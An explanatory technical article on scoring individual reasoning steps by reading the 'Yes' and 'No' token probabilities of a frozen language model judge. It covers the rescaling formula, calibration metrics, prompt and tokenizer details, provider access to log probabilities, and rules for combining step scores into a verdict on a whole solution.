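# Scoring reasoning steps with the Yes and No token probabilities of a frozen language model

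## What does it mean to score a reasoning step, and where did the yes/no method come from?

A large language model can check reasoning as well as write it. One way is to show it a problem and part of a worked solution, ask "Is this step correct?", and read the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The yes/no score of the step is the probability of "Yes" after the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This takes little compute because the model needs no training for the task and doesn't have to write out an opinion. Since 2022, researchers have used such scores to find mistakes, choose between alternative solutions and supply rewards in training.

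### Tokens, steps and prefixes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far ends in "12 × 8 =" and only three tokens can come next, "96", "98" and "86", with logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs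 the model again. "Yes" and "No" are also tokens, so the same calculation gives their probabilities after a question about a step.

A frozen model is one whose weights don't change for the judging task. Many frozen judges are chat models that have had extensive training, but none in marking steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use token probabilities from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and stress that its developers did not train it on step-level correctness labels. The judge is whichever model answers the question about the step. If the same model also wrote the step, the procedure is self-evaluation.

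A step is one unit of a written solution that can be right or wrong. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it as a run of tokens that forms a coherent piece of reasoning, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion. The usual rules for deciding where a step ends, such as at the end of a sentence or at a blank line, are crude. In *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of marked solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some models used too many blank lines and others put several inferences in one paragraph, so they had a language model divide the solutions more evenly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided the problem by training the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Where the breaks fall affects the score, since a paragraph with three claims gets one number for all three. The prefix is the problem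 together with all steps up to and including the one being judged.

### Why score steps at all

Checking a final answer against a key is much easier than checking the reasoning behind it. But an early mistake invalidates the steps that depend on it, and mistakes often come early. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall within the first four steps on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). On olympiad problems, where flawed solutions average almost nine steps, a large share fall between the second and sixth steps. A checker that examines the solution so far after each step could stop it at the first error, or restart it from the last good step.

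A right answer can also rest on wrong reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with correct final answers, written by open models from 2024 and earlier. The experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Newer models also make such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 154 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the right answer to hard physics questions, and 24 of them contained a false step. A checker that looks only at final answers would accept all 24. The researchers counted any false claim, even one made while trying out an approach, so an error doesn't necessarily invalidate the argument.

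Another reason to score steps is diagnosis. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that final-answer accuracy does little to show what went wrong inside a solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, human graders marked more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions correct from beginning to end. Marking the other 68 wrong is accurate, but it doesn't show where they failed.

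### Correct, useful, or likely to succeed

A reasoning step can be scored on whether it is correct, whether it brings the solution closer to its goal, or whether a solution that begins with the steps up to and including this one will end in the right answer. The literature does not always distinguish between these three questions.

Suppose a solver has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The step "1 + 2 + 3 = 6" is correct but makes almost no progress. The step "pair the first number with the last, which gives 50 pairs of 100" is wrong because each pair adds up to 101. But pairing is the key to the problem, and a strong model may well notice the error and still arrive at 5,050.

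Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call correctness "validity" and group the other two questions under "utility". Some researchers take utility to mean progress, and others take it to mean the chance of a right answer. That chance depends on both the prefix and the model that finishes the solution. The standard estimate, described in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), is $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of continuations sampled from the prefix and $K$ is the number that reach the known answer. Progress is then the change in this chance from one step to the next. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward from 2024 that sums this chance and a term for such a change.

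Because sampling is easy to automate, researchers often use $K/N$ as a stand-in for correctness. *SCAN* (2025) objects that the resulting labels measure the ability of the model that completes the solution, which can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained step scorers on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The scorer trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by sampling got 40.1 points out of 100 for locating first errors. Training on the same solutions labelled by a language model gave 46.5, and training on about 264,000 human-labelled samples gave 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick the one of eight solutions most likely to have the right answer, with 65.9 for sampled labels, 65.3 for model labels and 64.9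 for human labels. This second result is weaker evidence, because the scores differ by only one point and a plain majority vote among the eight got 66.2, but it is what one would expect if sampled labels teach a scorer to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer.

Human labels also mix the questions. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step positive only if it was correct and made progress, and neutral if it was merely correct and reasonable. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the right solution can't be reached without revising the step, a rule it credits to Uesato and colleagues (2022). *PRMBench* (2025) includes redundancy among its error types, so an unnecessary step counts as an error.

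Even when a score is meant to measure only correctness, papers disagree about whether a true statement without a proof counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, and Yeadon and colleagues do not call a plausible claim false just because its support is incomplete. *LeanPRM* (2026), whose labels mark the first unjustified step, attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but does not test that explanation. A prompt that asks only "Is this step correct?" does not specify which standard the judge should apply.

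Steps after the first error are even harder to judge. Suppose step 3 computes $x = 2$ where it should be 3, and step 4 doubles that to get 4. Step 4 could be labelled either way, because its algebra is valid but its result is wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling only the earliest error in each solution.

### Trained scorers and the price of labels

The main alternative to a frozen judge is a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether whole solutions reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to predict a label after the last token of each step. They tested their PRM on recent school and competition exams by having it choose among 100 candidate solutions per question. It picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with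 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data.

A PRM can score a step from a token probability, as a yes/no judge does. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) takes its step score from the probability of a single token that means "no error". Unlike the frozen judge, its model has first learned from labelled steps when to produce that token. Other PRMs replace the output layer with a small network that outputs one or two numbers. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that some authors use the name PRM for models that predict eventual success, so you can't tell from the name alone what a published score measures.

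Labelling reasoning steps takes a lot of human work. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000 as the PRM800K dataset. Before the main phase, labellers had to mark 30 test problems and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level mathematics skills, gave each solution to three of them, and added up to two more when they disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators didn't agree enough. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where it was. The main appeal of a frozen judge is that it needs no labels to produce a score, though checking whether the score is any good still requires some.

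### Ranking well and being calibrated

Discrimination is how well scores rank correct steps above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute size. Calibration is how closely scores match how often the scored items are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives the example that about 80% of the responses that receive a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

Take ten steps from ten different solutions, six right and four wrong, and three imaginary judges.

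| Judge | Scores of the six right steps | Scores of the four wrong steps | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for all six | 0.85 for all four | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 for all six | 0.6 for all four | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right step scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting half. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Judge A orders every pair correctly, so it scores 1. Judge B orders 12 correctly, ties 10 and reverses 2, so it scores (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71. Judge C ties all 24, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

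Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the steps into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right steps in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of steps in each bin. With ten bins of equal width, Judge A's right steps fall in one bin with a gap of 0.05 and its wrong steps in another with a gap of 0.85, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Judge A ranks the steps perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it gives wrong steps a score of 0.85. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. With five bins, all of Judge A's scores fall in the same bin and its ECE drops to 0.31.

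Judge C has an ECE of zero and is useless. It knows that 60% of the steps are right and repeats that number every time. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but refuse to decide anything by it for this reason, and rely on measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the true label $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

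A lower Brier score is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so it can be hard to interpret alone. Judge A has the worst Brier score in the table, even though its scores are easy to correct and no correction can help Judge C. A handful of labelled steps would be enough to show that Judge A gives 0.95 to right steps and 0.85 to wrong ones, and after correcting for that it would make no mistakes.

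Benchmarks of whole solutions mostly use first-error F1, which combines how often the judge identifies the first wrong step of a flawed solution ($a$) and how often it passes a flawless one ($b$). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$, which stays low if either is low. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels found 29.8% of the first errors on Omni-MATH and passed 86.1% of the flawless solutions. Its F1 is 44.3, where an ordinary average would be 58. Locating an error from step scores requires a cut-off, below which a step counts as wrong. A judge that scores steps like Judge A would flag nothing at a cut-off of 0.5 and have an F1 of zero, but it would have a perfect F1 at 0.9.

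### From whole answers to single steps

The yes/no method grew out of asking a model about its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions. They then showed the models each question again with the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score was the probability of the "True" option, called P(True). It was reasonably calibrated when the prompt included worked examples but poorly calibrated without them. Some of the answers were complete solutions to word problems, but each solution got a single score as a whole.

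The research organisation Ought applied the question to individual steps in the same year. In *Checking reasoning steps*, a chapter of Ought's tutorial on building programs out of language model calls, the model sees a problem and the first few steps of an answer, and has to say whether the last of them is correct, "assuming that the previous steps are correct". That clause avoids the problem of judging steps that follow an error, but it makes the question slightly different from whether the step is true. The program repeats the question for every prefix of the answer and returns the probability of "Yes" each time. On a four-step problem about sharing out cookies, with every step right, the scores were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Ought attributed the lower scores to harder arithmetic. The chapter has no date, but *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022) announced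 the tutorial on the Alignment Forum on 28 September 2022, and Ought (2022) announced it on its own site on 6 October. The chapter's only reference is a 2021 paper on trained verifiers, so it is unclear whether Ought had P(True) in mind.

In May 2023, two papers used step scores in search procedures. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* asked the model "Is this reasoning step correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" as one of its rewards. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, which credits Kadavath and colleagues for the idea, used a multiple-choice question with worked examples in the prompt and took the probability of option A as the score.

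## How is the score computed, from prompt to number?

To score a solution, a program divides it into steps, writes a prompt for each step and runs the judge on each prompt. One run of the network over the whole prompt, called a forward pass, produces a logit for every possible next token. The program reads the logits of "Yes" and "No" and rescales them into a score.

### Building the prompt

The procedure is simplest in Ought's cookie problem, where Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solver has to find how many each person eats. Ought stores a four-step solution as a list. To score step 3, the program prints the problem, the numbered steps 1 to 3, and the question "Is step 3 correct, assuming that the previous steps are correct?" It then adds an instruction to reply "A: Yes" or "A: No" and ends the prompt with "A:", so that the next token should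 be the verdict.

This prompt leaves out step 4. Omitting later steps lets a program score a solution while a model is still writing it, which search methods depend on. It also gives the judge less evidence, since an absurd final answer can reveal an earlier mistake.

The four scores that the program returned belong to these steps:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
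| 2. 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 3. 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| 4. The answer is 6 cookies per person | 0.83 |

All four steps are right, so a perfect judge would score them all close to 1. The division gets the lowest score, and the last step, which only repeats the result, gets the highest. Ought also ran the prompt for step 4 on its own and got 0.837, compared with 0.828 in the run over all four steps. The chapter doesn't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to read much into the second decimal place. Combining the four scores into a verdict on the whole solution is a separate problem.

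### From two logits to one score

Call the two logits $z_Y$ and $z_N$. Softmax turns them into the probabilities $p_Y = e^{z_Y}/Z$ and $p_N = e^{z_N}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. The yes/no score $s$ is the share of "Yes" in the two together:

$$s = \frac{p_Y}{p_Y + p_N} = \frac{e^{z_Y}}{e^{z_Y} + e^{z_N}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_Y - z_N)}}$$

In the second expression, $Z$ cancels. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_Y}$ gives the third, which is the logistic function of $z_Y - z_N$. So the score depends only on how far the "Yes" logit is above or below the "No" logit. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "Yes" logit is higher by 1, 2 or 3, the score is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95, and if it is lower by the same amounts, the score is 0.27, 0.12 or 0.05.

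The curve is very flat near its ends. A lead of 5 gives 0.993 and a lead of 7 gives 0.999, although the ratio of the "Yes" probability to the "No" probability is more than seven times larger at 7. Rounding scores to two decimals turns every lead above about 5.3 into 1.00, so it's safer to store the difference between the logits. You can also recover that difference from an unrounded score $s$ as $\ln(s/(1-s))$.

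Many services return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. The formula still works because both log probabilities contain the same term $-\ln Z$, which cancels in the subtraction. If "Yes" has a log probability of −0.598 and "No" has −2.198, the difference is 1.6 and the score is 0.83.

Temperature, a setting that makes sampled text more or less varied, is easier to get wrong. It divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. If a program reads the probabilities after that division, a difference of 1.6 between the Yes and No logits gives a score of 0.83 at a temperature of 1 but 0.91 at a temperature of 0.7. This changes the scores but not the ranking of steps by yes/no score. A related setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before sampling. With top-p at 0.95, a "Yes" with a probability of 0.96 would be the only token left, and its probability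 would become exactly 1. To keep scores comparable across studies, the program should read the probabilities before either setting is applied.

### What the rescaling hides

Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" a probability of 0.111. The score is the "Yes" probability divided by the sum of the two, 0.55/0.661, or about 0.83. The remaining 0.339 is spread over other tokens, but "Yes" or "No" is still the likely reply, so the score compares two replies the model might have given.

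Now suppose "Yes" has 0.004 and "No" has 0.001. The score is 0.004/0.005, or 0.80, almost the same as before. But if the program let the model reply, the model would start with something other than "Yes" or "No" 99.5% of the time, perhaps "Let", as in "Let's check the arithmetic", or "The". The score is based on two very unlikely replies, and there is little reason to expect their ratio to be informative about the step.

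The sum $m = p_Y + p_N$ distinguishes the two cases, although the score alone does not. The sum is 0.661 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, and it is good practice to record it with every score. The minimum acceptable sum is a matter of judgement. A low sum usually has a simple cause, such as a prompt that leaves room for an introduction or a program that looks up the wrong spelling of "Yes". Printing the five or ten most probable tokens for a few prompts will normally show the cause.

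Some methods skip the rescaling and use the raw next-word probability of "Yes". *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* does this in its search method, RAP. So does *VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a search method for problems that include an image. At each step, its judge, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, answers whether all the sub-questions so far are useful and whether the latest answer is correct. The reward is the geometric mean of the two "Yes" probabilities, $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$. For example, raw probabilities of 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for correctness would give a reward of 0.6. A high VReST reward therefore reflects usefulness as well as correctness.

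The raw probability of "Yes" is $p_Y = s \times m$, where $s$ is the yes/no score and $m$ is the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The raw probability and the score are nearly equal when $m$ is close to 1 for every step, but they can rank steps differently when $m$ varies. Suppose one step has "Yes" at 0.45 and "No" at 0.05, and another has "Yes" at 0.55 and "No" at 0.40. The second step has the higher raw probability, 0.55 to 0.45, but the first has the higher score, 0.90 to 0.58. The score's ranking seems better, since the judge is nine times as likely to answer "Yes" as "No" for the first step.

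If "Yes" has probability 0.004 and "No" has 0.001, the raw "Yes" probability at least doesn't look like an endorsement, but it does look like a firm "No". A step with a badly formatted prompt therefore gets the same low score as a step with a glaring error. Reporting $s$ and $m$ separately avoids both problems.

It isn't clear whether Ought's program returns the raw probability of "Yes" or the rescaled one. The chapter calls a function that classifies the reply as "Yes" or "No" but doesn't show whether that function rescales. This matters most for step 3, which scored 0.51. If that number is rescaled, the judge found "Yes" and "No" almost equally likely. If it is raw, the probability of "No" could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.49, which would put the rescaled score between 0.51 and 1.

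Temperature affects the raw probability less predictably, because dividing the logits by the temperature also changes how much probability goes to the other tokens. RAP samples at a temperature of 0.8 by default, and VReST samples at 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Neither paper's description of the reward specifies whether these settings apply to it.

### Which tokens count as "Yes"

Most vocabularies contain several tokens for "Yes". Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word after it, so "Yes" and " Yes" with a leading space have separate entries and separate logits. "yes" and "YES" may also have their own. Whether the model is likely to produce the version with a leading space depends on the last character of the prompt. Ought's prompt ends in a colon with no space after it, so the natural continuation is " Yes", and the program looks up the versions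 with a leading space. If the prompt ended in a space, the natural continuation would be "Yes" without one.

Looking up the wrong version can change the score a good deal. Suppose a judge spreads its probability like this:

| Spelling | "Yes" | "No" | Score from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading space, capital | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| No space, capital | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| No space, lower case | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
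| All three together | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

The numbers are invented, and in practice one spelling tends to get most of the probability. But here, a program that reads only the second row would give the step a score of 0.57, even though about 71% of the judge's "Yes" or "No" replies, counting all spellings, would be "Yes".

The remedy is to add up the spellings before rescaling. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, does this for the words "True" and "False", in a study where small open models judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions. These are whole answers and not steps, but the calculation is the same. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of single-token spellings of "True", their combined logit is

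$$\ell_{\text{True}} = \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} e^{\ell_v}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of spelling $v$. "False" gets a combined logit in the same way, and the score is the logistic function of the difference. This is the same as adding up the probabilities of each set and rescaling the two sums, as in the last row of the table.

Phalod's program also puts a space after "Answer:" at the end of the prompt to make the next token more predictable. If the tokenizer has no usable single token for "True" and "False", the program uses "1" and "0" instead. It saves the list of token numbers it used with the results of each run so that people can check later which spellings went into a score.

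The fallback addresses a limitation of the method, which reads only one token and so requires each verdict to be recognisable from its first token. This is rarely a problem for "Yes" and "No", which are short and common. A longer word such as "Incorrect" may be split into pieces, and the logit of its first piece also covers every other word that starts with that piece.

### How the question is put

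Most recent judges are chat models, whose training text has special markers around each turn of a conversation. Software adds these markers to the prompt using the model's chat template. For a yes/no score, the prompt should end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the model has learned to begin its reply there. Without the template, the model may treat the prompt as a document to continue and add another step to the solution instead of answering.

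If a model reasons before it answers, that reasoning has to be turned off. Otherwise its first token normally begins a passage of reasoning, and "Yes" and "No" have almost no probability at that point. Some models have a setting for this. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), a study of how far to trust the verdicts of language model judges, turned off thinking mode in the Qwen3.5 models it tested. Letting the judge reason first and then reading its verdict is a different method, with different drawbacks.

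Worked examples in the prompt can teach the model the answer format. The usefulness prompt in VReST contains four, two with the answer "Yes" and two with "No", each followed by a reason. The correctness prompt contains none and asks only for "Yes" or "No". The reward therefore multiplies a score obtained with examples by one obtained without, and a 0.7 may not mean the same in both. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* uses handwritten examples based on solutions to training problems, with a rationale for each judgement. Examples make the prompt longer and can change the score as well as the format, so scores from two studies that ask the same question with different examples are not directly comparable.

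The beam search paper uses a multiple-choice format, which avoids long answer words that may be split into several tokens, since a letter is a single token in almost any vocabulary. However, the judge then has to connect the letter to the option it stands for. The order of the options can bias the result, and so can the wording of any of these questions.

Gadetsky and colleagues use the signs "+" and "−" in place of Yes and No. They instruct the model to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning and to reply to each step with one of the two signs and no explanation. The score is the probability of "+" after the probabilities of the two signs are rescaled to sum to 1.

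| Method | What the model judges | Token behind the score | Rescaled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | A step, assuming the earlier ones are correct | " Yes" | Not stated |
| RAP | A step | "Yes" | None described |
| VReST | Usefulness of the sub-questions and correctness of the last answer | "Yes", for each question | None described |
| Self-evaluation beam search | A step, as a multiple-choice question | "A" | None described |
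| Gadetsky and colleagues | A step, after signs for the earlier ones | "+" | Yes, over "+" and "−" |
| Phalod | A whole answer | "True", all spellings together | Yes, over both sets |

The reply format can also remove nearly all the variation from the score. Automated systems often have a judge reply in JSON, a format with named fields that software can read easily. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check summaries and factual claims this way. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, which means a logit difference of about 7 or more on practically every item. They attribute this to the JSON format, but their judge also wrote an analysis before its verdict, and that analysis may have settled the verdict whatever the format. In either case, a probability taken from the verdict field of a long structured reply is a poor substitute for one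 taken directly after the question.

### One query per step, or all steps in one pass

Ought's program sends a separate query for every step, so the judge reads step 1 of a ten-step solution ten times. Gadetsky and colleagues instead lay out the whole solution as one conversation. The user's first turn contains the problem and step 1, the assistant's turn contains a sign ("+" or "−"), the user's next turn contains step 2, and so on. Their program fills in the signs itself, then reads the probabilities that the model gave to "+" and "−" at each sign's position.

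A single pass can score every step because a language model predicts each token only from the text before it. If the program puts a "+" after every step, the model's prediction after step 5 depends on the problem, steps 1 to 5 and the four earlier plus signs. The later steps are also in the input, but they can't affect that prediction.

Like the second half of Ought's question, the plus signs present the earlier steps as already approved. The instructions' rule that every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong seems to conflict with this, but it never applies because the sequences used for scoring stop at the first minus sign.

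The disadvantage is that the judge reads a growing record of approvals, and language models tend to continue patterns. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this when they put about 13 solutions into one sequence so that the model could use the earlier ones as examples. The combined score could be misleadingly high if every solution had the same label, such as an error in the first step or no errors at all, wherever the errors really were. They added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two extremes. They describe the effect only across solutions, but a long run of plus signs within a single solution could plausibly have a similar influence. Separate queries avoid this because the judge never sees earlier verdicts.

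The difference in cost is easy to estimate. For a problem of $P$ tokens, $T$ steps of $L$ tokens each and a question of $Q$ tokens, separate queries process

$$TP + L\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} + TQ$$

tokens in total. The middle term grows with the square of the number of steps. The table assumes a problem of 100 tokens, steps of 50, a question of 30, and 10 tokens per step for the sign and the turn markers in the one-pass layout.

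| Method | Tokens for 10 steps | Tokens for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queries | 4,050 | 46,200 |
| Separate queries, with caching | 900 | 3,300 |
| One pass with signs | 700 | 2,500 |

Caching avoids most of the extra computation. The software keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when a new prompt starts with the same text. This works well with Ought's layout because the prompts for steps 3 and 4 are identical up to the end of step 3. If each prompt had the step number at the top, the software could reuse very little, because the prompts would differ almost from the start.

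All three figures are for reading, which is much faster than writing because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. If the judge wrote a 200-token comment on each of ten steps, it would have to generate 2,000 tokens in sequence. For the same reason, when RAP simulates how a solution might continue, it drops rewards that take a lot of computation, such as the agreement among several sampled answers. Its appendix gives self-evaluation as an example of a lightweight reward.

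Timings for VReST give a rough idea of how much time scoring adds. On a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, sampling ten solutions and taking a majority vote took 15.3 seconds per question. Choosing among ten solutions with the yes/no reward took 18.6 seconds, roughly a fifth longer. The reward uses two queries per solution, both about its last step, so the extra 3.3 seconds cover 20 queries, at about a sixth of a second each.

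A search takes far more compute than a single score because it has to generate many candidate steps and score each one. VReST runs up to ten rounds of as many as eight steps, with five candidates for each step, and the full search took 109 seconds per question. In the beam search paper, generating one solution to a grade-school word problem took about 300 tokens without search and 27,700 with guided search, including the text the judge has to read. The researchers attribute the increase largely to drawing 16 samples for each partial solution they keep.

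### Where the probabilities can be read

A yes/no score requires access to token probabilities, which commercial providers restrict more than they used to. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in the reply. According to the page, support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, and a separate guide covers the exceptions. Qi and colleagues report that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 returned log probabilities only if the user set its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI is also retiring several of its older chat models, and the reference page lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

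The formula needs the probabilities of both "Yes" and "No", so the program has to request a list of the most probable alternatives as well as the probability of the token the model wrote. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows a working request for the top 20 on GPT-4.1 nano. The request uses Responses, the newer interface that OpenAI recommends for new projects, but GPT-4.1 nano had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

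Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), describes scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Since then, users have reported on Google's developer forum that newer models lack the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got no log probabilities from either model, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature, and says it had worked until that day. A reply there says it had stopped working on 2.5 too, which contradicts the first report. These are users' experiences, not Google's stated policy, so anyone planning to use Gemini as a judge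 should test the exact model first.

Citing Anthropic's documentation, Qi and colleagues write that the company offered no log probabilities for any version of Claude as of March 2026. They add that several other providers also document no support for them.

Models with downloadable weights have none of these restrictions, because anyone who runs one can read every logit, either directly or with standard software. In vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, the usual way is to request a number of top log probabilities and look up the token by its number in the vocabulary, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* vLLM can also return log probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which the one-pass layout needs because its plus signs are part of the input. OpenAI's option covers only the tokens of the reply, so its users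 would have to send one request per step.

A list of top tokens may leave out "No" when the judge gives "Yes" a very high probability. The program can still calculate a minimum score, since a missing token can't be more probable than the last one listed. If "Yes" has 0.93 and the fifth and last token has 0.004, then "No" has at most 0.004 and the score is at least 0.93/0.934, or about 0.996. Using zero for the missing token is riskier. Ought's program returns a score of 0 if it finds no entry for " Yes", so a reply in an unexpected format would be indistinguishable from a confident rejection.

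When a provider returns no probabilities, a user can estimate the yes/no score by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and taking the share of "Yes" among the "Yes" and "No" replies. This method is slow, and the estimate is noisy. With 100 replies and a true score of 0.8, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 0.04, and telling 0.99 from 0.999 would take at least several hundred replies. The user must also be able to set the temperature, which OpenAI did not allow for its reasoning models in March 2026 while reasoning was switched on.

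## How are step scores combined into a verdict on a whole solution?

Once a judge has scored every step, a program must combine the scores into one number per solution to choose among several solutions, or use them to locate the first mistake to repair a solution. Simple formulas can do both without running the judge again, but two reasonable formulas can produce opposite verdicts from the same scores.

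### Four ways to get one number

A solution's score is usually the lowest step score, the last step score, the average of the step scores, or their product. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several subjects, defines the first three rules.

The product treats each score as the probability that its step is right, and a solution as right only if every step is right. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step, however many other steps are doubtful. The mean lets good steps make up for bad ones. This is strange for mathematics, where one false step can spoil the result, but some systems use the mean, including the trained scorer in *TrajSelector* (2025). A variant is the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product for a solution of $T$ steps.

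The last-step rule relies on the final score reflecting all the earlier steps. This is reasonable if the score predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, but much less so if the judge has to assume the earlier steps are correct, as in Ought's prompt, because then the last step only has to follow from them.

The table applies the rules to Ought's cookie solution, whose steps score 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, and to two invented twenty-step solutions. In the last column, one step in the middle scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95.

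| Rule | Ought's four steps | Twenty steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps, one at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Minimum | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Last step | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the product and the minimum rank the solution with the glaring error below Ought's, which is correct. The mean dilutes the error's low score with the scores of nineteen good steps, and the last-step rule leaves it out because it uses only the final step's score.

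### When the product is a probability

The chance that every step is right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1 \text{ right})$$

The product of the scores is the probability that every step is right only if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. Ought explicitly prompts for this conditional probability, and Gadetsky and colleagues get much the same effect by placing plus signs after the earlier steps.

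Multiplying step scores can give the wrong probability for the whole solution if the judge is asked only "Is this step correct?" Suppose step 1 has a 0.8 chance of being right and step 2 copies its result, so that both are right or both are wrong. The whole solution then has a 0.8 chance of being right. A judge that takes the question literally should give each step 0.8, but the product is 0.64 because it counts the same doubt twice. A judge that assumes step 1 is right when scoring step 2 should give step 2 a score of 1, which makes the product 0.8.

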